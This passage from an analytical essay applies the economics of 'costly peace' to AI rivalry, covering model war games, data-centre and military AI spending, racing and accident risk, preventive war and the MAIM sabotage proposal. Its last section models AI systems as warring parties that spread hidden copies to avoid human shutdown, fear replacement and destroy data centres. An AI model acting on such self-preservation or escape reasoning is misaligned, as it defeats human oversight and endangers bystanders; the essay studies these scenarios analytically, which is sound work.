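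The models gave more similar advice on arms control than on escalation. Of the 28 pairs of models, 10 differed significantly on arms control and 27 on escalation. The escalation answers were also unstable, with a model giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. Every arms-control question included a local official's opinion, so there is no way to tell how much that opinion swayed the advice.

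Each question is separate, and its answer has no consequences. A model that rejects the agreement does not have to pay for weapons, and it cannot go to war to end the expense. The arms-control questions therefore show what models recommend when asked about a treaty, but not whether they would keep to one, or would prefer war to the cost of arming without a treaty. Jensen and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they stress that the scenarios have no correct answers.

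A closer test would be to have models play the game that the Californian students played. A researcher could keep the cost of arming high, vary the chance of further rounds, and add the version in which the winner keeps paying for arms. If models fought less in that version, the cost of arming would be part of their reason for fighting. The researcher would have to change the numbers and wording, because models may have learned the published result in training. Each model would also have to play many times, since a single answer might not be typical.

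## Which AI spending counts as arming

In the experiments, researchers told the players what arms cost. Company accounts and national budgets don't show an equivalent figure for AI, because most AI spending buys something useful apart from the rivalry. The same data centre can train a model for the army and answer customers' questions. Counting its whole price in A would make an AI rivalry look much more expensive than it is.

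Spending is arming to the extent that both sides would gain by cutting it together. Suppose two states each spend 100 a year on data centres. The last 20 brings each state services worth 12 and keeps it level with its rival, which is worth another 10. A state that cut the 20 alone would save 20 and lose 22, so neither does. If both cut it, each would save 20 and lose only 12, because they would still be level. Together they waste 16 a year, and that amount belongs in A.

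The result depends on the terms of the cut. If one state is ahead, equal cuts might lock in its lead, and the state behind would refuse them even though both were wasting money. The cut has to leave the balance between the rivals roughly unchanged, or include a payment that makes up for the change. "Both sides" also has to include everyone in each country. Amazon and Google might both profit if they agreed to build less, but their customers would be worse off. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention critics who similarly complain that government plans to slow AI down could mainly protect the companies already in front.

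### Company data centres

Five American companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

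Most of this is ordinary investment by the test. If American and Chinese companies all halved their data centres, people would lose services that they pay for. Capacity that companies build only because a competitor would otherwise get ahead might be arming. Four of the five companies spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in, as we would expect in a race. But companies also invest ahead of revenue when they expect demand to grow. If that demand never appears, the spending is a bad investment rather than arming.

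A bigger problem for the costly-peace argument is that much of the rivalry is between American companies. A war with China would not stop Amazon and Google from spending to outdo each other, so that spending is part of r as well as A and gives the United States no reason to fight. However, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that easing the race between the two superpowers would take some pressure off the race among a handful of companies.

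### Weapons and cyber defence

Military AI comes closest to pure arming, since a drone built to destroy the rival's drones is worth little if neither side has any. In April 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, asked Congress for $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also includes $46 billion for government-owned AI computing and $2.9 billion for other AI projects. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

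Congress has not agreed to most of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still seeking about $50 billion through a separate budget procedure. He called it a one-time investment. If so, a war would save little of the money. But he also expects the department to go from hundreds of thousands of attack drones this year to millions in later years, and it would have to maintain and replace them.

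Even this spending is not all arming against one rival. The drone request includes $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites, and some of those defences would also be useful against terrorists or smaller states. The $46 billion for computing would replace scattered groups of chips that the department considers inefficient, so part of it might save money even without a rival.

The budget request also includes about $20.5 billion for cyber operations and security, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. If two states cut only their cyber defences, each would be easier to attack, and both would probably be worse off. They would gain by cutting offence and defence together, but they would still need some defence against criminals. Arming is therefore what each state spends on attacking the other, plus the extra defence it needs because the other might attack.

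Protecting AI projects has costs that don't appear under "security" in any budget. The political scientist Karl Mueller describes them in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). States that fear sabotage may have to harden buildings, restrict access and duplicate equipment, all of which slow the work. Protecting only some points may achieve little, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. Mueller also points out that most such measures give a state little power to attack others. They raise A, but unlike drones, they shouldn't frighten the rival into spending more.

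### Chips and export controls

Chip factories are useful to any country, but two rivals may each build their own because neither trusts the other to keep selling. Suppose each country could buy the chips it needs for 100 a year and would have to pay 130 to make them at home. If both make their own, each spends an extra 30, and only that 30 counts as arming. Even 30 may be too high, because home production also protects against earthquakes and accidents abroad, and a country might pay something for that protection even if it had no rival.

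The Department of War has asked for $113.1 billion to strengthen American defence industries, partly to reduce dependence on adversaries. That total covers critical minerals and missile parts as well as chips, so it can't be used to estimate spending on duplicate chip supply. Duplication may also reduce the losses from war, because a country that makes its own chips loses less if fighting cuts off trade. The same spending would then raise A and lower W.

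An export ban costs a government almost nothing to announce, but both countries lose trade. The seller gives up profits, and the buyer pays more or goes without. These losses are a cost of peace, like those from the sanctions on Iraq. Whether both sides would gain by ending a ban depends on how well it works. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that American restrictions did not stop Chinese firms such as DeepSeek from developing competitive models. If so, the ban gives the United States little advantage, and both countries would do better if the United States lifted it and China scaled back the industry it is building to replace American chips. If the ban does hold China back, it may reduce what the United States spends on staying ahead, and ending it might leave the United States worse off.

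### How dual use cuts both ways

Technology with both civilian and military uses is cheaper to keep as a weapon than purely military equipment. A tank earns nothing in peacetime, but a data centre that costs 10 a year and earns 9 has a net cost of only 1. If rivals can get much of their military strength from equipment that mostly pays for itself, A is low and a war would save them little. The winner would also keep running its data centres for civilian uses, so fighting would not save the money it spends on them.

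A rival can see the whole data centre but can't tell how much of it is for military use. Suppose State 1 uses 10 of its 100 units of computing for military purposes, but State 2 thinks the figure could be as high as 40. State 2 may prepare for 40, and State 1 may respond to those preparations. Both then pay for real weapons because neither can see how few the other has, so part of the cost of State 1's ambiguous data centre falls on State 2.

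Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical and run through the whole economy, so inspectors would have to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about the country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe also think AI makes civilian equipment quicker to convert to military use, perhaps in hours instead of months. A state could then keep to a limit on weapons and still be able to raise a large army quickly.

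Whether observers can tell military technology from civilian technology depends partly on choices that governments make. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched satellites with liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. No comparable difference yet separates military from civilian AI. Even if one did, data centres would be harder to limit than missiles, because a state that closes a data centre loses income as well as military capability.

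### A bounded estimate

Adding the five companies' $828 billion to the American military requests for autonomous systems ($74.2 billion), AI computing and projects ($48.9 billion) and cyber ($20.5 billion) gives about $972 billion. This total is rough because it includes money that Congress may never grant, requests that cover several years, and company spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It also leaves out China and every other country.

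Nobody knows what share of this spending comes purely from rivalry, so the shares in the table are illustrative. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, puts world military spending at $2,887 billion in 2025. The last two columns use the formula from the condition for war to calculate the value of saving the yearly cost forever.

| Share that is pure rivalry (illustration) | Yearly cost | Compared with world military spending | Total saving at δ = 0.9 | Total saving at δ = 0.97 |
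|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $49 billion | 1.7% | $0.5 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 20% | $194 billion | 6.7% | $1.9 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| 50% | $486 billion | 17% | $4.9 trillion | $16.2 trillion |

The cost of a war is even more uncertain. Bilmes and Stiglitz put the Iraq War above $1 trillion for the United States, which was fighting a much weaker country. Nordhaus's figure for the Second World War, 130% of a year's national income, would be about $40 trillion at today's American income of roughly $30 trillion. If a war between the United States and China cost both countries a combined $10 trillion, the savings would exceed that only if half of the total AI spending was pure rivalry and both were very patient. At $40 trillion, the savings fall far short in every case.

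The table also overstates the benefit of war, because it assumes that the war is certain to be decisive and that all the wasteful spending comes from rivalry with the enemy. If two-thirds of that spending came from American companies competing with each other, the largest saving would fall from $16.2 trillion to $5.4 trillion.

Two things point the other way. First, AI spending comes on top of ordinary military budgets, and a government deciding whether to fight would count both. The United States, China and Russia together spent $1,480 billion on their armed forces in 2025. Second, AI spending is growing much faster than military spending. World military spending rose by 2.9% in 2025 after inflation, while company spending on infrastructure nearly doubled over the past year. Ferguson mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years. Half of that would be $900 billion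 a year, nearly a third of what the world now spends on its armed forces. For now, though, the money wasted on AI rivalry is probably too small to make a great-power war look cheap by comparison.

### Accidents as a cost of peace

Racing also raises the risk of an accident. A developer in a hurry has less time to test a system before using it, and if a powerful system fails, it could harm the developer's rivals as much as the developer. By the same test, this added risk is a cost of arming if both sides would gain by slowing down together.

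Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled an AI development race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each competitor chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose two equal teams each take enough care to have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if they win. Each has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1, so each expects 0.45. If one team takes less care, lowering its chance of avoiding disaster to 80% but raising its chance of winning to 60%, it expects 0.48. The other team has the same incentive to take less care. Once both have done so, each again has a 50% chance of winning and expects only 0.40.

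*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies get through this period in 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A single rule limiting the research of all three to the level that is best for them jointly lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%.

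The companies in the model hurry mostly because of the prize for arriving first, and only a little because each bears just part of the danger it creates. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk, by 0.083. A company with no interest in beating the others would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. Even if all three companies had to devote a quarter of their computing to safety, five times the usual share in the model, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6% if they did not slow down.

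These numbers are a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% as an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's formula implies that the common rule would cut research on new capabilities from half of all computing to less than 0.1%. The calculation also ignores what customers would lose by waiting. The benefit of delay depends on safety research making steady progress. Without that progress, a slower pace would only mean living longer with dangerous systems.

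Other models reach different conclusions about whether danger restrains a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because a player that holds back still suffers if its rival causes one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved beyond what safety research can handle, so the leader can make itself safer by pausing. Both firms race when the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. Restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress, because a cheater can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The models differ mostly on whether one side can reduce the danger by stopping alone, and a state that expects its rival to continue at full speed has reason to think that it can't.

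States may not judge the risk as carefully as the players in these models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led them to take more risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state, partly because it makes the rival more likely to race. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. That would lower the risk of war through miscalculation,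 but not the risk from a developer that has skipped its tests.

The expected damage from even a small added yearly risk of an accident can exceed the money spent on arming. If an accident would do damage equal to one year of the world's income, roughly $115 trillion, and racing adds 0.2 percentage points to its yearly chance, the expected cost is $230 billion a year, more than the 20% case in the table. An added risk of 0.5 points would cost $575 billion a year, more than the 50% case. Both risk figures are illustrative, but nobody could confidently rule out risks that small.

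An accident that ended everything would matter even more. In the province example, a 1% chance each year of permanently losing the province would reduce the value of peace from 9.0 to about 8.3, as much as raising the arms bill from 0.10 to 0.17 a year. At an arms bill of 0.07, where the states narrowly preferred peace, the same risk would reduce its value from 9.3 to about 8.5, which would make them prefer to fight.

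This holds only if the war would end the risk. The winner would have to slow down afterward, and no other country or company could still be racing. The war would also have to be short, because governments at war have more reason to hurry new weapons into use and less time to test them.

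## Could states racing for advanced AI come to prefer war?

Most warnings about a war over AI describe a state that attacks because its rival is about to win. That would be a preventive war, caused by a power shift, and it could happen even if racing cost nothing. Costly peace would be the cause if neither side were about to win, but the matching, spying and sabotage needed to stay level cost more than a war would.

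Preventive war and war to escape the cost of arming call for different remedies. A state that expects to lose the race would be less likely to start a preventive war if its rival could credibly promise not to abuse a victory, but that promise would not reduce the cost of keeping pace. Reducing that cost would make peace less expensive to maintain, though it would not reassure a state that still expected to lose.

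### Attacking before the rival wins

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from an assumption shared by people who want the United States to race, that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other, including a nuclear power. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the project was to succeeding, or expected to win themselves, which would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

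Suppose a state values its independence at 10. It thinks a rival's AI project has a 40% chance of success, after which the rival would subjugate it. Attacking the rival's data centres would cost it 2 on average, including the risk of a wider war, and would cut the chance of success to 15%. The attack reduces the state's expected loss from 4 to 1.5, which is more than the attack costs, so the state attacks. This decision does not depend on the cost of the state's own AI programme.

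If the state thought there was a 30% chance that a victorious rival would leave it alone, the attack would save only 1.75 and would not be worthwhile. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could create this kind of doubt by showing that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival. Gestures that only cost money do not work well, because an aggressive government would pay for them too. It has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained government does, since it would go on to dominate everyone. A government's aims may also change once it has that power.

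Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger measures. The United States could place assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word, or build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But the assets may be worth too little to matter compared with world domination, and nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Still, a rival that is unsure whether AI could bring world domination needs less reassurance than one that is certain it could.

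In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon disputes the premise that advanced AI would let a state defeat a nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without being able to test the operation beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. If Fearon is right, there is no sudden power shift to prevent. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He also thinks China might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then put the results to better use, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

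Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the chance of a preventive war is low. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Attacking to keep a monopoly would still be preventive war if the monopoly would otherwise end. But a state with a monopoly might be able to hold its rivals back through sabotage and export controls, and its decision would then depend partly on what those measures cost.

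Nobody appears to have published a formal model of an AI rivalry in which the yearly cost of staying level is itself the reason for war. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, states choose whether to speed up, weighing the gains from arriving first against the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers, such as misuse, that could give rivals a reason to cooperate. The closest work is a proposal for keeping the peace through sabotage, because it shows what staying level might involve.

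### A standoff kept up by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state makes clear that it will disable any foreign AI project that could dominate other states or escape human control. A state would start by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly attack data centres and power plants with cyberweapons, and use missiles only if those methods failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage, but they think states need to manage it carefully.

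For the threat to work, each side has to know when the other has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a forbidden project is one where AI systems design their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, objects that waiting until a project reaches this point leaves almost no time to respond. AI is taking over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. A model trained to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign spies would know even less.

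Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the dangerous phase would probably last months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threat. This is a fair answer to the claim that vague threats cannot deter, but a vague limit is expensive to police because each side has to watch every large project that might be approaching it.

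How much this matters depends on how long the standoff lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it is "not meant to persist for decades", and Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "some years" until states can verify each other's conduct. After that, they hope, richer and friendlier powers could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. If so, a war would save only a few years of expense. Otherwise, maintaining the standoff would probably get harder, because cheaper computing would let more groups run dangerous projects in more places.

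The target bears most of the cost of sabotage. A hacker may need very little money, while burying a data centre to protect it takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this an advantage, since a state that protects a dangerous project has less left for research. But the United States and China would sabotage each other, so both would have to pay for protection.

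In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly. The essay's author had yet to see even missile strikes stop AI development in a game. This is an armed peace in which each side arms partly by sabotaging the other's work. A few games are weak evidence of what governments would do, but they suggest that the standoff could become a lasting expense without ending the race.

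Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks threats to attack a rival's AI facilities are not credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. The paper instead proposes that both states promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, disperse and protect their own data centres, and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over racing or restricting AI.

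Resilience is expensive too, but much of it would also protect against terrorists and accidents, so a state would still need it after defeating an enemy. This largely residual arming gives a state less reason to fight than the same amount spent on sabotaging one enemy.

### The price of permanent containment

MIRI proposes setting the limit much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, because these are easier to watch than research. MIRI accepts that such limits would delay other benefits of advanced AI, and the costly-peace argument is strongest here. An early limit makes it less likely that one state slips past it and wins, but both states lose the benefits of more advanced AI, most of which they could enjoy under a late limit.

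Suppose early limits cost the United States and China 1% of their present combined income in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on up to 20% a year from the twentieth year on. If they value each year's income at 0.97 of the previous year's, the total loss is about five years of their present combined income. Spending 1% a year on spying and sabotage forever would cost only a third of a year's income. A conventional war that cost half a year's income and certainly ended the rivalry would be far cheaper than the limits, and the winner could develop AI without worrying that its rival would overtake it.

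This case doesn't depend on a power shift, because neither state is about to win as long as the limits hold. It resembles Coe's account of Iraq, in which containment worked but cost too much. Both states would be better off sharing the benefits than fighting a war, but an agreement to share them, like an unarmed peace, would require each state to trust the other not to race ahead in secret.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that victory would end the restraint. States might hold AI back because they distrust each other or because they do not know how to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that automating AI research at full speed would very probably lead to a loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards. If so, a careful winner would still have to go slowly. If four-fifths of the restraint were for safety, the saving from a war would fall from about five years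 of income to one.

The estimate also assumes that the limits would block ordinary uses of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. If so, states could ban it and lose little. MIRI, however, objects that general progress in AI brings dangerous abilities with it. If MIRI is right, an effective ban would have to cover much of the most useful AI, and containment would cost far more than any current budget for spying or defence.

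### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

The half-year of income above is the cost of a conventional war. A nuclear war might cost the two countries another ten years of income, equivalent to losing 30% of it every year forever. The table shows how much a war would have to save each year to meet the condition for war, again with δ at 0.97.

| Chance that the war becomes nuclear | Expected cost of war, in years of combined income | Yearly saving needed if the war is certain to be decisive | Yearly saving needed if it has a 50% chance of being decisive |
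|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1.5% of income | 3% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 16.5% | 33% |

Even if half of current American AI spending were purely for rivalry with China, that half would equal only about 1% of the two countries' combined income of roughly $50 trillion. China's spending would add to that, but only the much larger cost of giving up useful AI could reach most of the figures in the table.

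The top rows of the table are also the least realistic for a war that ends the rivalry. Such a war would have to remove the other government or permanently destroy its ability to build advanced AI, and a nuclear state is most likely to use its weapons when it is about to lose everything. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which a state losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war. A higher chance of decisive victory therefore comes with a higher chance of catastrophe.

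A limited strike on data centres would be less likely to escalate, but it would only delay the rival. Suppose it set the rival's programme back three years and saved the two states 1% of their income in each of those years, or 0.03 years of income in total. A 1% chance of nuclear war has an expected cost of 0.1 years of income, which exceeds the saving even without counting the damage from the strike itself. Repeated strikes would add another yearly cost to the rivalry.

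Nuclear weapons can also lower the cost of peace. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. By the same reasoning, the United States or China could fall well behind in AI without being conquered, and much of what each spends to keep up would be unnecessary for its survival. Leaders may still spend it for prestige, or because they fear that Fearon's reasoning is wrong.

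Fearon thinks AI could make nuclear deterrence expensive by making submarines and launchers easier to find, since states would then pay for decoys and new ways to deliver their warheads. Russia already seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defences. Every improvement in detection could force another round of spending. But if the new weapons worked, war would remain as costly as before, so states would spend more on arms without war becoming a cheaper way to end that spending.

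### Third countries and economic growth

Defeating China would not stop anyone else from building advanced AI. The easier it becomes to build, the more countries the winner would have to contain, and the less the war would save. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states in any case, so the winner would still have to pay for those controls after the war. A war could also damage the chip industry in Taiwan, on which Western AI depends, so the winner might wait years for the benefits it had fought for. The costly-peace argument holds only if just two states can build advanced AI and the winner of a war between them could still build it afterward.

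Economic growth could make the problem smaller. Patell and Guest point out that if powerful AI produced massive growth, sums that look very large today might seem trivial. Their warning is about financial guarantees, but it also applies to the cost of a standoff. If containment cost 3% of income today, and that cost grew by 2% a year while income grew by 10%, it would fall to about 1.4% of income in ten years. A richer country would also lose more in a war.

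Economic growth makes containment more affordable only if the cost of containment grows more slowly than the economy. Rivals may spend more as they get richer because there is more to protect and to seize. If containment works by holding AI back, it also prevents the growth that would have made it affordable. Growth therefore helps most where states limit a few dangerous projects and leave the rest of AI alone.

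### What would have to change between the United States and China

A costly-peace war between the two countries would be plausible only if holding back AI cost them several per cent of their income every year, if most of that restraint came from distrust of each other rather than concern for safety, and if they expected the standoff to last. If the standoff had a 20% chance of ending peacefully each year, a war with a 10% risk of going nuclear would need to save them about a third of their income each year, compared with 4.5% without that chance. A government that shares Hendrycks and Khoja's hope of a transition within some years therefore has almost no reason to fight a costly-peace war.

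Leaders would also have to think that they could win without a nuclear war. An AI system that seemed able to find all of a rival's submarines might persuade them. But such a system would also shift power, giving the state with the vulnerable submarines a reason to strike first. If war followed, it might be hard to tell whether the cause was fear of losing or the cost of preventing a loss.

Mazarr expects AI to advance through many small and uneven steps, and reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. Wildeford also criticizes the sabotage proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. If Mazarr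 is right, a preventive war is less likely, but the rivalry could last much longer, which would make peace more expensive. Gradual progress would also give the two countries more time to find a cheaper arrangement.

### Weaker pairs of states

The condition is easier to meet when a strong state faces a rival without nuclear weapons. Suppose a state with a lead in AI spends 0.2% of its income each year to hold back such a rival, and the rival loses the same amount. After a victory, the leader would still have to spend 0.1% a year, so the two states together would save 0.3% a year. At δ = 0.95, a certain victory would save 6% of a year's income in total, so a war that cost them 5% between them would be worthwhile. If the war had only an 80% chance of being decisive, the expected saving would be 4.8%, and they would be slightly better off at peace.

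The situation most like Iraq in 2003 is one where a single state has a monopoly on advanced AI and wants to keep it. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI projects to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. But a state with a monopoly would have to contain every country that could build advanced AI. Defeating one of them would save only the cost of containing that country, and the others might respond by seeking nuclear weapons.

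Two middle-sized states that buy their AI from abroad cannot stop each other's suppliers from developing better systems, so their AI rivalry is mostly about drones, cyberweapons and other military equipment. If a war would cost half a year of their combined income, δ is 0.95 and victory would save 3% of income a year, they would fight if the war had more than about an 83% chance of being decisive. A foreign supplier that rearmed the loser could easily push the chance below that. A supplier that sold both sides cheap weapons would lower the cost of peace, though it might also make an attack more tempting.

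Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia would attack because it feared domination, and the expense of competing would matter little. Fearon's account of North Korea suggests that such a state could take the cheaper course of no longer trying to keep up in AI and spending its money on protecting its nuclear weapons from attack.

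## AI systems as the warring parties

An AI system that controlled resources and pursued its own goals might have no citizens who die in its wars and no leaders who leave office, unlike a state that depends on AI. This could change every variable in the condition for war. Suppose two such systems share the income from a stock of compute, worth 1 a year in total, and each guards its share against the other. As with the province, a war would leave them more to share if D(A − r)/(1 − δ) is greater than W.

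The table starts from the province figures (δ = 0.9, D = 1, W = 0.6, r = 0.02 and A = 0.10) and changes them to values that might suit AI systems. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI systems. War games between language models don't supply them either, because arms cost the players almost nothing. The new values are therefore illustrations, based mostly on how software works.

| Change | Expected saving from war | Cost of war | Cheaper option |
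|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.6 | War |
| δ rises to 0.99 | 8.00 | 0.6 | War |
| D falls to 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.6 | Peace |
| W falls to 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | War |
| r rises to 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.6 | Peace |
| A falls to 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.6 | Peace |
| δ, D, W and r all change as above | 0.72 | 0.1 | War |

The planning horizon has the largest effect. If D, W and r changed but δ stayed at 0.9, a war would save 0.07 and cost 0.1, and the two systems would keep the peace.

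### How software changes each variable

A system that does not age, and whose goal has no deadline, has little reason to prefer this year's income to next year's. At δ = 0.99, fighting would be worthwhile for a saving of only 0.006 a year. This depends on the war's damage being temporary, which is likely if the damage is mostly to chips that would soon need replacing anyway. It is less clear that AI systems would be patient. A system that cares only about its current task has a δ near zero, and even a patient one must expect its developers to replace it. If there were a 30% chance each year that one of the two systems was retired and the rivalry ended, the total discounted saving at δ = 0.99 would fall from 8 to about 0.26. Fear of replacement could also make a system fight, but then the cost of arming would not be the cause of the war.

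A decisive victory is harder to achieve when AI systems can easily copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that an AI system that expected humans to shut it down might spread copies of itself across the internet. Suppose the loser of a war has hidden 20 copies and the winner has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The winner then has only a 36% chance of finding them all, well below the 75% at which war and peace are equally good in the example. If the chance for each copy were 99%, the chance of finding them all would be 82%.

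However, a hidden copy can't do anything without hardware to run on. The winner could also take over the loser's data centres and run its own copies there almost immediately, whereas a conquering state has to govern people who resent it. D would therefore be low if anyone could rent spare compute and high if a few data centres held most of it. D is probably the most uncertain of the five variables.

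The cost of war, W, is likely to be lower for AI systems. They can restore lost copies from backups, so their main loss would be damaged hardware, and an attack through software might leave even that intact. But a losing system might destroy whatever it could not keep. Salib and Goldstein compare this to retreating armies burning their own crops, though wiping a data centre would take far less time.

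W also leaves out harm to bystanders. Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside cities, so two AI systems could fight a war in which they lost little but many people died.

Hidden copies also raise r, because the winner has to keep searching every machine that could run one for as long as some might survive. The winner may have to police its own copies too. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), variants of an AI system that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than the others, so the population stays aligned with humans only if someone reliably punishes the deviants. A victorious system could face the same problem if its copies drifted away from its goals. Searching and policing both make war less attractive, and the effect on r seems the easiest of the five to predict.

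A could rise or fall as a result. Salib and Goldstein assume in their model that attackers have the advantage, but they do not test this. A defender can study its own code, repair a flaw once and copy the repair to every machine, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Both must spend compute searching for flaws. Arsenals would not last, because a secret flaw is useless once the rival repairs it. Two long-standing rivals therefore could not build up their weapons and then only maintain them, which suggests that arming would keep using a lot of resources unless defence became much easier than attack.

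### Where costly peace fits among the causes of conflict

The two systems might fight even though both would prefer an unarmed peace to a war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* presents a taxonomy, developed with Martin and DiGiovanni, of the ways this can happen to rational AI systems. Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that all the parties would have preferred. The table applies the taxonomy to a costly-peace war, using the province figures.

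| Cause of costly conflict | Does it explain the war? |
|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | No, both sides know each other's strength and costs |
| Inability to commit to a cooperative outcome | Yes, neither can bind itself to stay unarmed |
| A prize that the parties can't divide or draw lots for | No, they can split a yearly income in any proportion |
| Settling on a bad outcome although a better one would hold | No, an unarmed peace would not hold, because either side would gain by arming secretly |
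| Incompatible demands that each side has committed to | No, neither has made any |
| Fear that the rival will punish cooperation | No, each side knows what the other will do |

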